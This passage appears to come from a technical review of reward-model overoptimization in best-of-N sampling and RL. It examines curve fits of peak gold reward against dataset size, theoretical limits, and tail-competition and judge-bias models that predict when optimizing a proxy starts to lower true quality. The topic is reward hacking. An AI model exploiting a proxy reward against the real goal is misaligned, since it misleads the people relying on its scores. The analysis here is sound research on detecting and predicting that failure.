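The analysis was repeated with exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses to imitate ideal KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Curves of the form a + b·f(n) were then fitted to the peaks from ten dataset sizes. The table gives the share of variation these curves explain in four of the ten settings.

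| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | √(log n) | log n | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% |

With noisy labels, the log n and √(log n) fits for the smallest proxy were also hard to tell apart, though log n fit slightly better. The paper's tests did favor √(log n) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

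The functions are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where log n rises from 6.4 to 12.6. If the two fitted curves agree at both ends of this range, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

If peak gold reward were proportional to √(log n), with no intercept, 500 times more data would raise it by only about 40%. If it were proportional to log n, the same increase in data would almost double it. The fitted curves include an intercept that the theorem lacks, so they test the shape of the growth but not the 40% figure.

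The theorem is also difficult to match to the experiment. N = 8,192 corresponds to a divergence of 8.0 nats. With p = 1, the data limit would exceed this after about 1,500 comparisons, and further data would not change the predicted maximum. n remains the constraint up to 300,000 comparisons only if p is below about 0.5%. At that value, the theoretical limit doubles over the range of the experiment instead of rising by 40%.

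More seriously, the theoretical model excludes the kind of generalization that reward models depend on. It treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. The evaluation used new prompts and new responses, so the theoretical policy would have no information about them. Each training response also appeared in only one comparison. In the model, such data identify the winner of each pair, which is on average 0.56σ better than a random response, but cannot distinguish between winners. The gain therefore could not exceed 0.56σ, even with unlimited data.

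The growth in the experiment must come from similarities between responses, which the theory leaves out. The √(log n) law describes the observed peaks well, but the theorem doesn't explain why it holds for reward models. Gold scores on four prompts that the team examined were also not normally distributed, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22.

The theory also describes only the best attainable gain. Its ideal proxy equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it never creates a gap between average proxy and gold reward. A larger divergence budget never reduces the attainable gain, though it eventually stops increasing it. The formula can therefore describe how the height of the measured peak depends on n, but not the decline after the peak.

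### Predicting the turn

A fall can occur with light-tailed scores if the proxy is less consistent about bad responses than about good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze questions with checkable answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct responses exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. Suppose that both kinds of score are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct responses have the higher mean but wrong ones have the larger spread, accuracy first rises and eventually falls to zero. The highest wrong score typically catches up at about

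N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

This derivation comes closest to predicting the fall, because a developer can estimate all four quantities before running best-of-N at scale. It also allows the result to be worse than the starting policy, which a derivation that assumes independent errors does not.

Pairwise accuracy determines only how the curve begins. Best-of-N accuracy improves from N = 1 to N = 2 if a correct response outscores a wrong one more than half the time. Suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses and 1.3 for wrong ones. The proxy then ranks 73% of correct–wrong pairs properly, but the probability that best-of-N selects a correct response approaches zero as N grows. If the two standard deviations are swapped, that probability approaches one, yet pairwise accuracy is still 73%, so no bound on pairwise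 error can distinguish the two proxies.

The estimate of N* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. The next table keeps the difference in means at 1.

| σ_w − σ_c | N* |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 270,000 |
| 0.25 | 3,000 |
| 0.30 | 260 |

The formula also assumes that scores stay normally distributed far into the tail, which a few hundred samples can't verify. Yano and colleagues describe N* as the approximate point where the two maxima cross, not the exact optimum. Their version without correctness labels fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents correct responses, so it would mislead a developer whose proxy prefers wrong answers on average. They report that results on synthetic data and real reward-model scores were consistent with the theory.

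Systematic bias can also make the curve turn. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025), a model predicts a number, and the reward is highest at a target that may differ from the truth. For example, if the predictions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the truth is 1 and the target is 3, a single prediction has a mean squared error of 2. Picking the highest-scoring of four predictions lowers the error to about 0.5, because selection moves the prediction toward the truth. Picking from a very large sample returns a value close to 3, with an error close to 4.

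Halder and Pehlevan use the mismatch between the reward and the true target to calculate the best number of samples. They also observed a finite optimum when language models answered mathematics questions and another model scored the answers. The calculation resembles Gao and colleagues' example of a proxy that overvalues length. But a developer would need to know the true target to use the calculation, and could then correct the reward directly.

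No one has used either theory to predict β for a reward model and then measured its gold curve. Both theories concern best-of-N or similar sampling, and none of the derivations produces the d log d term in the reinforcement-learning formula. The only evidence that β falls as proxies get larger still comes from curves fitted to optimization runs.
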